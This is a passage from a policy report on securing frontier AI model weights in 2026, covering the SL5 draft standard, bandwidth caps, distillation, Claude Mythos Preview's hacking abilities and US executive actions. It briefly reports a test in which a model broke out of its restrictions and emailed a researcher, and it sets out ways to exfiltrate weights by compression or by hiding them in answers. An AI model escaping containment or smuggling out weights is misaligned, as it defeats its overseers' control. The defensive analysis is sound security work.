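Suppliers would have to meet security rules, and the company would X-ray, test or inspect critical hardware for tampering. Incoming data counts as a supply too, because someone could plant text on the web that corrupts a model trained on it. The draft requires developers to hold outside data in a separate area and screen it. According to the draft, nobody can yet screen data reliably against a skilled attacker.

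Most of these controls adapt existing government documents. The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and adds requirements to its existing entries. This helps companies that already follow the catalogue, but older standards have gaps for AI. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and a thief who steals a late one has most of the finished model. In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that older standards do not sufficiently cover these checkpoints.

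The draft is also incomplete, since it covers only measures that take years to arrange and lets each company set its own cap on outgoing data. It would let a company's own security chief certify a building, whereas the government would send an accreditor. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of this self-certification as an open question, and the answer would matter a great deal to any regulator who relied on the standard.

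### How limits on outgoing data help

A cap on outgoing data works because a model's weights are far larger than the text it produces. For example, the weights of a model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), each stored in 16 bits, fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief could send them out in about 27 minutes over a link that carries 10 gigabits per second, but would need about 18.5 days over a link limited to 10 megabits per second.

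A security team could easily miss a 27-minute transfer. It has a much better chance of catching one that fills a link for 18.5 days, and it can cut the link before the thief finishes. The bandwidth cap also works if every alarm fails, provided it is built into hardware that the thief cannot reprogram remotely.

An answer that appears at 50 tokens (fragments of words) per second takes up about 1,600 bits per second, so the slow link could carry around 6,000 answers at once, enough for a company's own researchers. A public service giving a million answers at once would need about 1.6 gigabits per second, and at that rate an attacker could copy out the weights in under three hours. This may be why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about such caps. Some considered them an extremely useful tool that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

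The times also assume that the thief sends the weights uncompressed. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) explores how compression helps a thief, who may tolerate more damage to the model than a developer would. Compressing the weights from 16 bits per parameter to 4 would cut the 18.5 days to less than five.

Someone who had taken over a server could also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking that the answers leaving a server are ones the model would have produced. This is meant to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

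Very slow leaks hardly matter for weights. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* is about inspectors monitoring a data centre whose owner may cheat, but its finding that tolerating a few kilobits per second of hidden leakage makes isolation much cheaper also applies here. At 5 kilobits per second, the 2-terabyte model would take about a century to leak. A 256-bit encryption key would leak in a fraction of a second, though, and a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights would need only the key. The task force has left open whether its racks need shielding to the full military specification, and the answer probably depends on how well the keys are protected by other means.

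A cap does not stop someone from walking out with the weights, since a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. It also does not protect copies kept elsewhere or stop an attacker from sabotaging a model through incoming data. Customers can still misuse the model, because the cap lets through their requests and the model's answers.

### Theft, unauthorised use and distillation

A developer can end unauthorised access to a hosted model, such as the access a group gained to Claude Mythos Preview, by closing the account, but someone who has stolen the weights can run the model without the developer.

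Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, gives a rival some of what it would get by stealing the weights. The rival needs a reasonably good model and computing power of its own, and its model learns only the abilities that the rival's questions brought out. But the developer cannot take those abilities back, and the rival decides what safeguards its model has.

In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned about six companies distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A cap on outgoing data would not have stopped those companies, because a million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about 4 gigabytes, which would cross even the 10-megabit link in under an hour. RAND counts distillation among its 38 routes, and at SL3 it recommends an access control that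 limits how much any one account can ask. A company with several thousand accounts can get around that limit.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no known theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed theft appears to have come to light since. Attackers have breached leading AI companies in other ways, including by infiltrating Microsoft's email systems.

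Weights have leaked, however. RAND knew of at least one irreversible leak, and possibly a second, of a model that was then among the best available. A Meta language model appeared online in March 2023, and in January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak of a model whose performance approached GPT-4's. Both companies had given copies to selected outsiders, and the leaks apparently came from those recipients rather than from a break-in, so a developer that shares its weights also depends on its recipients' security.

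### Where developers stand

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) stated in September 2024 that no company met SL3. In May 2025 the head of the SL5 Task Force estimated, in a talk titled *Security*, that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and added that no company had said so publicly. By December 2026, according to the *Financial Times* report, OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. These judgements suggest slow progress, but they come from different people, who may not have applied RAND's measures in the same way. There is less published evidence on other developers.

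SL3 includes protection against insiders, which companies find hard to provide. When Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its stricter security tier in 2025, AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks companies' safety commitments, objected that this also weakened its promise to protect against outsiders. Hackers often begin by taking over an employee's account or laptop, which gives them that employee's access. RAND's analysis supports the objection, since it recommends many of the same measures against both insiders and people who impersonate them.

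Some companies also set low security targets. Sella Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, points out that version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework called for only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 does not cover attacks by criminal syndicates, let alone states. Nevo led RAND's 2024 report and has an interest in companies adopting its levels, but the gap between the danger and the target is plain from DeepMind's own text.

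The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the present course, developers will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research. If so, developers will have the models the SL5 draft is meant for before they have the buildings that should hold them.

### What companies cannot do alone

The limits on what a private company can do are clearest in staff vetting. A company can check public records and interview referees, but it cannot search intelligence files to find out whether an applicant works for a foreign service. State privacy laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely it can monitor employees. Thiergart and colleagues call their five-tier scheme the strongest a private company can manage, but doubt it is enough against a top-priority state operation. Nevo suggests that Congress could make exceptions to employment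 law, as it has for nuclear plants.

Only the government and its contractors can use the best encryption devices, which the NSA certifies, and the government's programme of trusted chip factories. Nevo also wants agencies to share their classified intelligence about attackers. He wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to test strategically important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with methods that commercial testers cannot legally or practically copy.

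In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society which steps would matter most. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first, and better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports came second. Confidential computing was fourth, public-private partnerships sixth, and tamper-proof hardware modules for storing weights eighth.

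The group's ranking by cost-effectiveness is very different, with a library of security guidance first, followed by specifications for expert attack tests and plans for responding to incidents. These are cheap and would help almost any company, but they would not stop a well-funded state. Several of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells attack tests and audits to AI developers, and they disclose that it could profit from the recommendations. Independent reviewers checked the paper for bias, but the high ranking of attack tests still deserves some caution. Irregular has much less to gain from a deterrence strategy.

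### Whether to require SL4 or SL5

Nevo gives two economic reasons for requiring companies to secure model weights. The first is that a company suffers only part of the harm when its model is stolen. If a foreign state stole a model and used it against hospitals, the hospitals would suffer most of the damage. The second is that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not. A rule that covered every leading developer would deal with this second problem, at least among companies in the same country. In a separate study of the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, RAND found that the bodies that set up compulsory security regimes there had also concluded that market forces were not enough.

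Cost is a weaker objection to SL5 when compared with planned spending on data centres. The SL5 draft gives no price, but Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost "tens of billions" of dollars, and proposes that the government own them. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, notes that data-centre companies plan to invest hundreds of billions a year, and that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. Every data centre that opens without it therefore makes a future requirement more expensive. *Compute in America* proposes that the government offer companies faster approval for energy projects and require adequate security in return.

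Delay could cost more than construction. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a 100-megawatt US data centre a year late would cost over $500 million, more than 5% of its lifetime value. The estimate is not specific to SL5, and it is unknown how long SL5 would delay a data centre. The task force hopes to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and to let a company switch to it within six months of deciding to. A developer that had made no preparations before finding that a model was dangerous would need years to reach SL5.

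Nobody has published a good estimate of how much SL5 would slow research, but the draft shows what would slow it. Researchers could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave, and would have to test and sign every program before running it there. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, because the sites would constantly exchange updates far larger than text, and a cap on data transfer low enough to prevent weight theft would also block those updates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposed using this effect to enforce a treaty against large training runs. The SL5 draft suggests carrying encrypted drives between sites, perhaps once a day, but calls the idea speculative. To reduce the slowdown, it would also let AI systems run experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, under looser rules.

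Some serious sceptics, including some of RAND's own experts, think AI systems cannot be protected from skilled state attackers, or only by slowing research so much that it is not worthwhile. An attacker has many possible ways in and needs only one. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage considers this position reasonable but disagrees, arguing that weights in particular are well suited to protection. The bandwidth example supports this argument, because few other secrets are so large that a thief needs days to move them, or can be used while so little data leaves the room.

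Research ideas are harder to protect than weights because, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains, they are spread across documents, code and people's memories, and someone can pass one on in a brief conversation. A state that failed to steal a model could still steal the methods behind it and train its own, but this would take a great deal of time and computing power. Weight security is therefore useful for keeping a lead of some months, and much less useful for keeping one of many years.

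In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) was more hopeful than the 2024 report, concluding that developers could already build SL5 facilities with proven technology if the facilities only ran models and did not train them. Devices that pass data in only one direction would separate the parts of the system. Such facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and very restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials. Nevo had proposed similar prototypes, partly as emergency shelters for models that turn out to be dangerous after training. A shelter would help only if nobody had copied the weights before they were moved there.

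These limits affect what a government could sensibly order. The isolated network in the SL5 draft has no public connections, so a company that had to keep every copy of a model there could not sell it over the internet. A custody rule would therefore also determine whether the company could release the model. SL4 allows a public service, with hardware limits on what can leave. It is probably the highest level a government could currently require for a model on general sale without ending the sale.

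SL5 makes more sense for models that a company uses internally and has no plans to release. A government could not require SL5 immediately, but it could require the slow preparations now, such as ordering chips with the right features and designing new buildings to the stricter rules. It would also need written standards to refer to. NIST (2026) held a workshop on data-centre security in July. The agenda included the SL5 overlay and a RAND standard for SL3, but there was no separate talk in that session on SL4, the level that matters most for public services.

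## April to June 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and the first US response

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but its ability to write and understand code also makes it very good at breaking into software. The US government had no settled procedure for such a case. Over the next two months, officials warned banks, objected to Anthropic's choice of customers, signed testing agreements with other developers and abandoned one executive order before President Trump signed another.

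### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks of use, the model found thousands of flaws that the software's developers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance and wrote many working exploits.

Anthropic described three cases. One flaw had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, and automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting it. In the third, the model combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

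The maintainers had fixed all of these by the time of the announcement. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the written details. A hash is a short fingerprint that does not reveal the details but lets the company prove later that it already had them. This kept the details from attackers, but outsiders could not check most of Anthropic's claim in April.

The best outside evidence came from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Almost a hundred of its engineers set aside other work to fix 271 flaws found with the model's help, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How a shadow AI tool transfixed Washington*. Bobby Holley, the chief technology officer for Firefox, wrote that any one of them would have been a red alert a year earlier. Sam Altman, the chief executive of Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", even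 though OpenAI was itself offering a new model with strong cyber skills through a programme for approved users that same month.

After finding a flaw, an attacker still needs a way to exploit it. Attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6% of known vulnerabilities, as Just Security points out. Writing an exploit used to take skilled people a lot of time, and a model that can do it within hours could raise that share.

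The 245-page document that accompanied the model also describes a test in which the model broke out of its restrictions and emailed a researcher. A model that can do this makes its own weights harder to protect, which is why the SL5 draft treats some models as a kind of insider.

Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block Mythos Preview's most dangerous outputs, so it withheld the model. It hoped to eventually offer equally capable models to everyone, and planned to test new safeguards first on a less dangerous Claude Opus model.

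### The British tests

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two ways the UK AI Security Institute tested the model's hacking skills. One was capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". The institute grades these challenges from non-expert to expert level, and on the harder ones it averaged results over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

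Each challenge tests a particular skill, whereas a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many machines. To test this, the institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

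Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens. Anthropic charged partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so an attempt that used the whole budget would cost between $2,500 and $12,500. That would deter a casual amateur but not a gang expecting a large ransom. The model's results were still improving when the budget ran out, so an attacker with more money could expect to do better.

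The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the result showed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

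A newer version of Mythos Preview soon overcame that failure. On 13 May the institute reported that it had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A government that tests a model only once, before release, may therefore have an outdated assessment a month later.

The institute has also struggled to predict the pace of progress. In November 2025 it estimated that AI cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" the faster rate, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

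### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave selected defenders access to the model under a programme called Project Glasswing. The 11 outside launch partners were Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised these organisations and the launch partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

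The plan was for these organisations to find and fix flaws in their own software, and in open-source software, before attackers had a similar model. Starting with a small group made sense because many other organisations depend on its products. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, users without access to Mythos Preview benefit too.

However, they benefit only if they install the fix, which has often taken weeks or months. Just Security describes schools, hospitals and utilities as the greatest concern, because they often cannot afford good defences and sometimes run systems so old that nobody issues fixes for them. These organisations may move to cloud services run by a few large companies with early access to the best models. That would probably make them safer, but more of the world's security would then depend on those companies.

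Partners used Mythos Preview as a hosted service, through Anthropic or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Offering it on those platforms probably put copies of the weights in more data centres, and each copy needed protection.

In October 2026 Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme with three tiers of access for security professionals.

### Briefings, banks and the NSA

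About a week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned technology executives on a call, according to a CNBC report relayed in *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (Varghese, 2026). They asked the heads of Anthropic, Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two cybersecurity companies about the security of their models and how to respond to cyberattacks. Anthropic also briefed senior officials on what Mythos Preview could do, according to a source in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

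On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury at short notice to make sure the banks knew about the risk from Mythos Preview and similar models and protected their systems. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Powell's presence showed the concern was about the whole financial system (*Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*, 2026).

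None of these five banks was among the partners Anthropic had named, so some of them may have heard about a tool they could not use to check their own systems. JPMorgan was a launch partner, but its chief executive could not attend. The meeting was private and informal, and *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, cites it as a reason to set procedures for such briefings.

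Officials and Anthropic described the decision to withhold the model differently. Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, spoke on television of Anthropic "agreeing to hold back the public release" until officials had worked everything out, which suggests the government had a say in when the model could come out. Anthropic's announcement mentions discussions with officials but presents the restriction as the company's choice and ties any wider release to better safeguards. Anthropic's version seems more likely, since many partners had been using the model for several weeks by 7 April. Hassett may have been describing a conversation in which officials welcomed a decision the company had already made.

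The White House put the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, in charge of coordinating its response, and his office also drew on the NSA's expertise. Congress created the office in 2021 to handle problems like this one that involve many agencies. But it has only 85 staff and little authority of its own, and Cairncross told senators at his confirmation hearing that he had no technical background in cybersecurity. Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, doubts that the office was really in charge. Frazier cites Politico's reporting that Bessent pushed for presidential action because he thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect banks and critical infrastructure.

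On 19 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said the NSA was using Mythos Preview, even though its parent department, the Pentagon, had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The sources did not know what the NSA used it for. Most other organisations with access were using it to scan their own systems for flaws.

Civilian agencies also wanted access. The Energy and Treasury departments help protect the electric grid and the financial system, and the model could show them where companies and local governments were vulnerable. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* quotes one official who accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" to win friends in government, and another who said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use its models. On 17 April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Bessent and the White House chief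 of staff, Susie Wiles, to discuss the government's use of the model and Anthropic's security practices. Trump had attacked the company in February, but on 21 April he said it was "shaping up".

### The unauthorised users

A small group of outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, retells Bloomberg's account. The group met in a private Discord chat, and one member was an Anthropic contractor who already had some access to the company's systems. The group guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, an AI training company.

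The group used the model regularly for about two weeks and still had access when Bloomberg published its report. It wanted to play with the model and did not use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a contractor's systems. The company had found no evidence that the group had affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

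Nothing in these reports suggests that the group obtained the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. Stronger protection for the weights would not have prevented that access, but stricter control of user accounts might have. For example, Anthropic could have required users to prove their identity each time they connected, so that knowing the model's location was not enough.

The incident also weakens a common argument for hosted models, that the developer can see who is using them. Anthropic said it was "investigating a report", which suggests that it learned about the group from journalists. Monitoring for attacks may miss people who are only playing with the model, but these users should not have had access.

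David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also thought that China must already have gained access. He offered no evidence, though a state would have had more reason than a group of hobbyists to seek it.

### The White House objects to 70 more organisations

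Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70 organisations to Glasswing, for a total of about 120. On 29 April an administration official confirmed that the White House had told the company it opposed the expansion. *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* (Lowenkron and Anderson) credits the Wall Street Journal with first reporting the objection.

White House officials opposed wider access to Mythos for two reasons, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. They worried that giving more organisations access would make misuse more likely, and that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing down the government's own use of the model. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, was among those who thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according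 to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic had signed deals for more capacity, but it would take time to arrive.

In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, an Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Compute is not a constraint", and said the company was in "collaborative conversations" with the government about adding more organisations.

The security argument had some merit, since the Discord group had just shown how easily access could spread beyond the approved list. But the 70 excluded organisations could not use the model to search their software for flaws, and they would be exposed once attackers had a similar model. Whether a larger group is safer depends mainly on how soon that happens. If a rival model is a year away, a small group has time to fix the most important software, but if it is three months away, there is much more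 reason to let in as many defenders as possible. Just Security expected other developers to catch up soon.

The argument about computing power has less to do with public safety, and it is not evidence that the 70 organisations were dangerous. It rests on the government's interest, as a customer, in not sharing a scarce service. That interest is legitimate when the customer is the NSA, but Anthropic could have met it by reserving capacity for federal agencies.

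According to the reports, officials told Anthropic that they disagreed with the expansion but did not cite any law, although this was reported in some headlines as the White House blocking it. Anthropic still had good reason to listen, because it was fighting the Pentagon in court and trying to regain the government's trust. This kind of pressure is quick and flexible, but the excluded organisations had no decision to appeal against and no published criteria to meet.

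The White House's objection also did not last. Around the start of June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in water, healthcare and communications, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). That was more than twice the number the White House had opposed adding a month earlier.

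### Testing agreements in May

On 5 May CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements in August 2024, and that CAISI had since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

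CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can find out what a model could do for someone who had jailbroken it or stolen its weights. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems. Versions with weakened or missing safeguards need at least as much security as the public version wherever they run, because a thief could misuse them without retraining them first.

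The company still decides whether to release the model. Officials "are not blocking releases", according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026), though their findings could affect how and when a model comes out. The agreements concern models' capabilities, and NIST's announcement does not mention inspecting how developers guard their weights.

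The public may learn little from these tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the results. CAISI did not answer when journalists asked in April whether it would publish its own analysis of Mythos Preview. The British institute had already published one.

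### The order that Trump abandoned

The White House had meanwhile drafted an executive order on reviewing models before release. Some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the federal agency that approves new medicines, but the draft ruled out mandatory licensing. It would have invited developers to give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to trusted partners.

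In late May the White House invited AI executives to the Oval Office to watch Trump sign the AI executive order, then cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks had lobbied against the order overnight, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Neither Bessent nor Cairncross knew he would postpone the signing.

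Sacks reportedly gave Trump two reasons. The first was that developers were already cooperating, as the CAISI agreements and Anthropic's work with the government on Mythos Preview showed. This is a weak objection to a voluntary scheme, since developers who already share their models lose little from an invitation to do so. The second reason, which is more serious, was that reviews might slow American companies while their lead over China was small. If the best models' cyber abilities double every 4.7 months, they grow by about 55% in 90 days, so a company that waited that long could fall well behind a rival that did not.

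Trump signed a nearly identical order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The main change was to cut the review period from 90 days to 30. The same rate of progress gives an improvement of about 16% over 30 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. This is plausible if a developer finishes a model at least a month before its planned release. But if testers found a serious problem near the end of the 30 days, the company would have little time to fix it.

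### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contains the rules for reviewing models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the scheme. The Commerce Department, whose staff had carried out the 40 evaluations, has only a consulting role.

The agencies must first develop classified tests of cyber abilities and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting other officials. Because the tests cover only cyber abilities, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

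Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass them, and for foreign governments to learn what the NSA considers dangerous. It also prevents developers from checking the results. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, objected that the NSA can label a company's model even if the company declines to take part in the scheme. The label alone imposes no duty under the order, but a company may still find it hard to refuse a review once its model is labelled.

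The agencies must also design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies as covered. Under the framework, developers can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose which trusted partners get early access.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offered three days would still comply with the order. The period also ends when the model goes to trusted partners, which may be well before it goes to the public. The order is therefore designed for a staged release like that of Mythos Preview, with the government first. It does not specify what happens if the reviewers find something alarming, and it gives them no power to delay the release. The agencies had to deal with such details in the framework, which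 they completed in the summer.

The joint choice of partners addresses the question that Anthropic and the White House had argued over in April. Officials now have a regular way to raise objections before a company has made its plans. But the order sets no rule for what happens when the two sides disagree, and, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* points out, it does not define "trusted partners". A company that needs the government's goodwill will probably give way. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and expected officials to extend their control to other aspects of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, criticized the order as voluntary and almost useless for protecting Americans.

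Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves any authority that agencies have under other laws, so the Commerce Department could still use its export-control powers against a model, as it did later that month.

Section 3 makes the government's access to a developer's model subject to "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These requirements reassure companies that officials will not leak their secrets. That concern is reasonable, because the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems could attract attackers. If an agency tests a model on its own classified network, it may need a copy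 of the weights there, which the requirements should protect.

The framework's rules for government access do not apply to the copies the developer keeps. A company could leave its weights on a poorly protected server, give the NSA 30 days of access under strict rules, and still comply fully with the framework. Section 1 of the order includes a promise to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but no later section sets a security standard for developers' weights or requires developers to report a theft. Section 4 directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, which might deter some criminals but not a foreign intelligence agency.

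The order is more useful to defenders. Section 2 sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate the search for software flaws and distribute fixes. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Glasswing had mostly left out such organisations at first. However, the order came with no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically asked for any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

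The deadline for the agencies' framework was also too late for the next models with these abilities. The agencies had until August to finish it, but according to a letter to Bessent dated 3 June (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Anthropic planned to release "Mythos-class" models to customers within weeks.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum on the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Most of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is about getting them the best models faster, but section 4(c) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the country's most advanced AI.

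The partnerships may include sharing intelligence about attackers, testing systems by attacking them, helping to vet staff, and improving the physical and cyber security of data centres. Agencies may also work with companies on security research that the companies could not do alone, and give them the kind of technical support that military suppliers receive. This is much of the help that RAND and the SL5 Task Force had said developers would need to defend against states.

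The memorandum also names distillation as a threat. In April, the White House had accused China of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Shared intelligence could help developers counter this, for example if an agency told a developer which accounts belonged to a foreign company.

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* confirms that the partnerships are voluntary, and the memorandum sets no minimum level of security for joining one. Companies that already take security seriously are the most likely to volunteer, and a careless developer with an equally dangerous model can decline to join.

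Another part of the memorandum gave officials 90 days to plan for more computing power, including high-security AI facilities, if Congress provides the money. Such facilities might serve as the emergency shelters that Nevo proposed. Section 5(e) also calls for "baseline AI security practices" for the military, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national-security role. These practices are the closest the memorandum comes to a security standard, but a private developer would have to follow them only if a contract or some other rule required it.

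## June 2026: export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, four days after Trump signed the memorandum, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred the company from letting foreign nationals use either model without a licence, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The department eased the controls on 26 June and withdrew them on 30 June. The department had relied on export law, which deals mainly with goods, software and technical information that leave the country. Someone who uses a hosted model receives only its answers, and the controls ended before a court could decide whether such use counts as an export.

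### The letter and the shutdown

The department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Dario Amodei that Anthropic needed an individual licence to export either model to any country or transfer it to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company failed to comply, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement would last until the department revised or withdrew it in another letter.

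Lawyers call the June directive an is-informed letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department can send one privately, and the requirement applies at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The June letter was far broader, covering everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own staff.

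The order barred access by foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut off access for everyone. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address or a billing card may reveal a country, but not the user's nationality.

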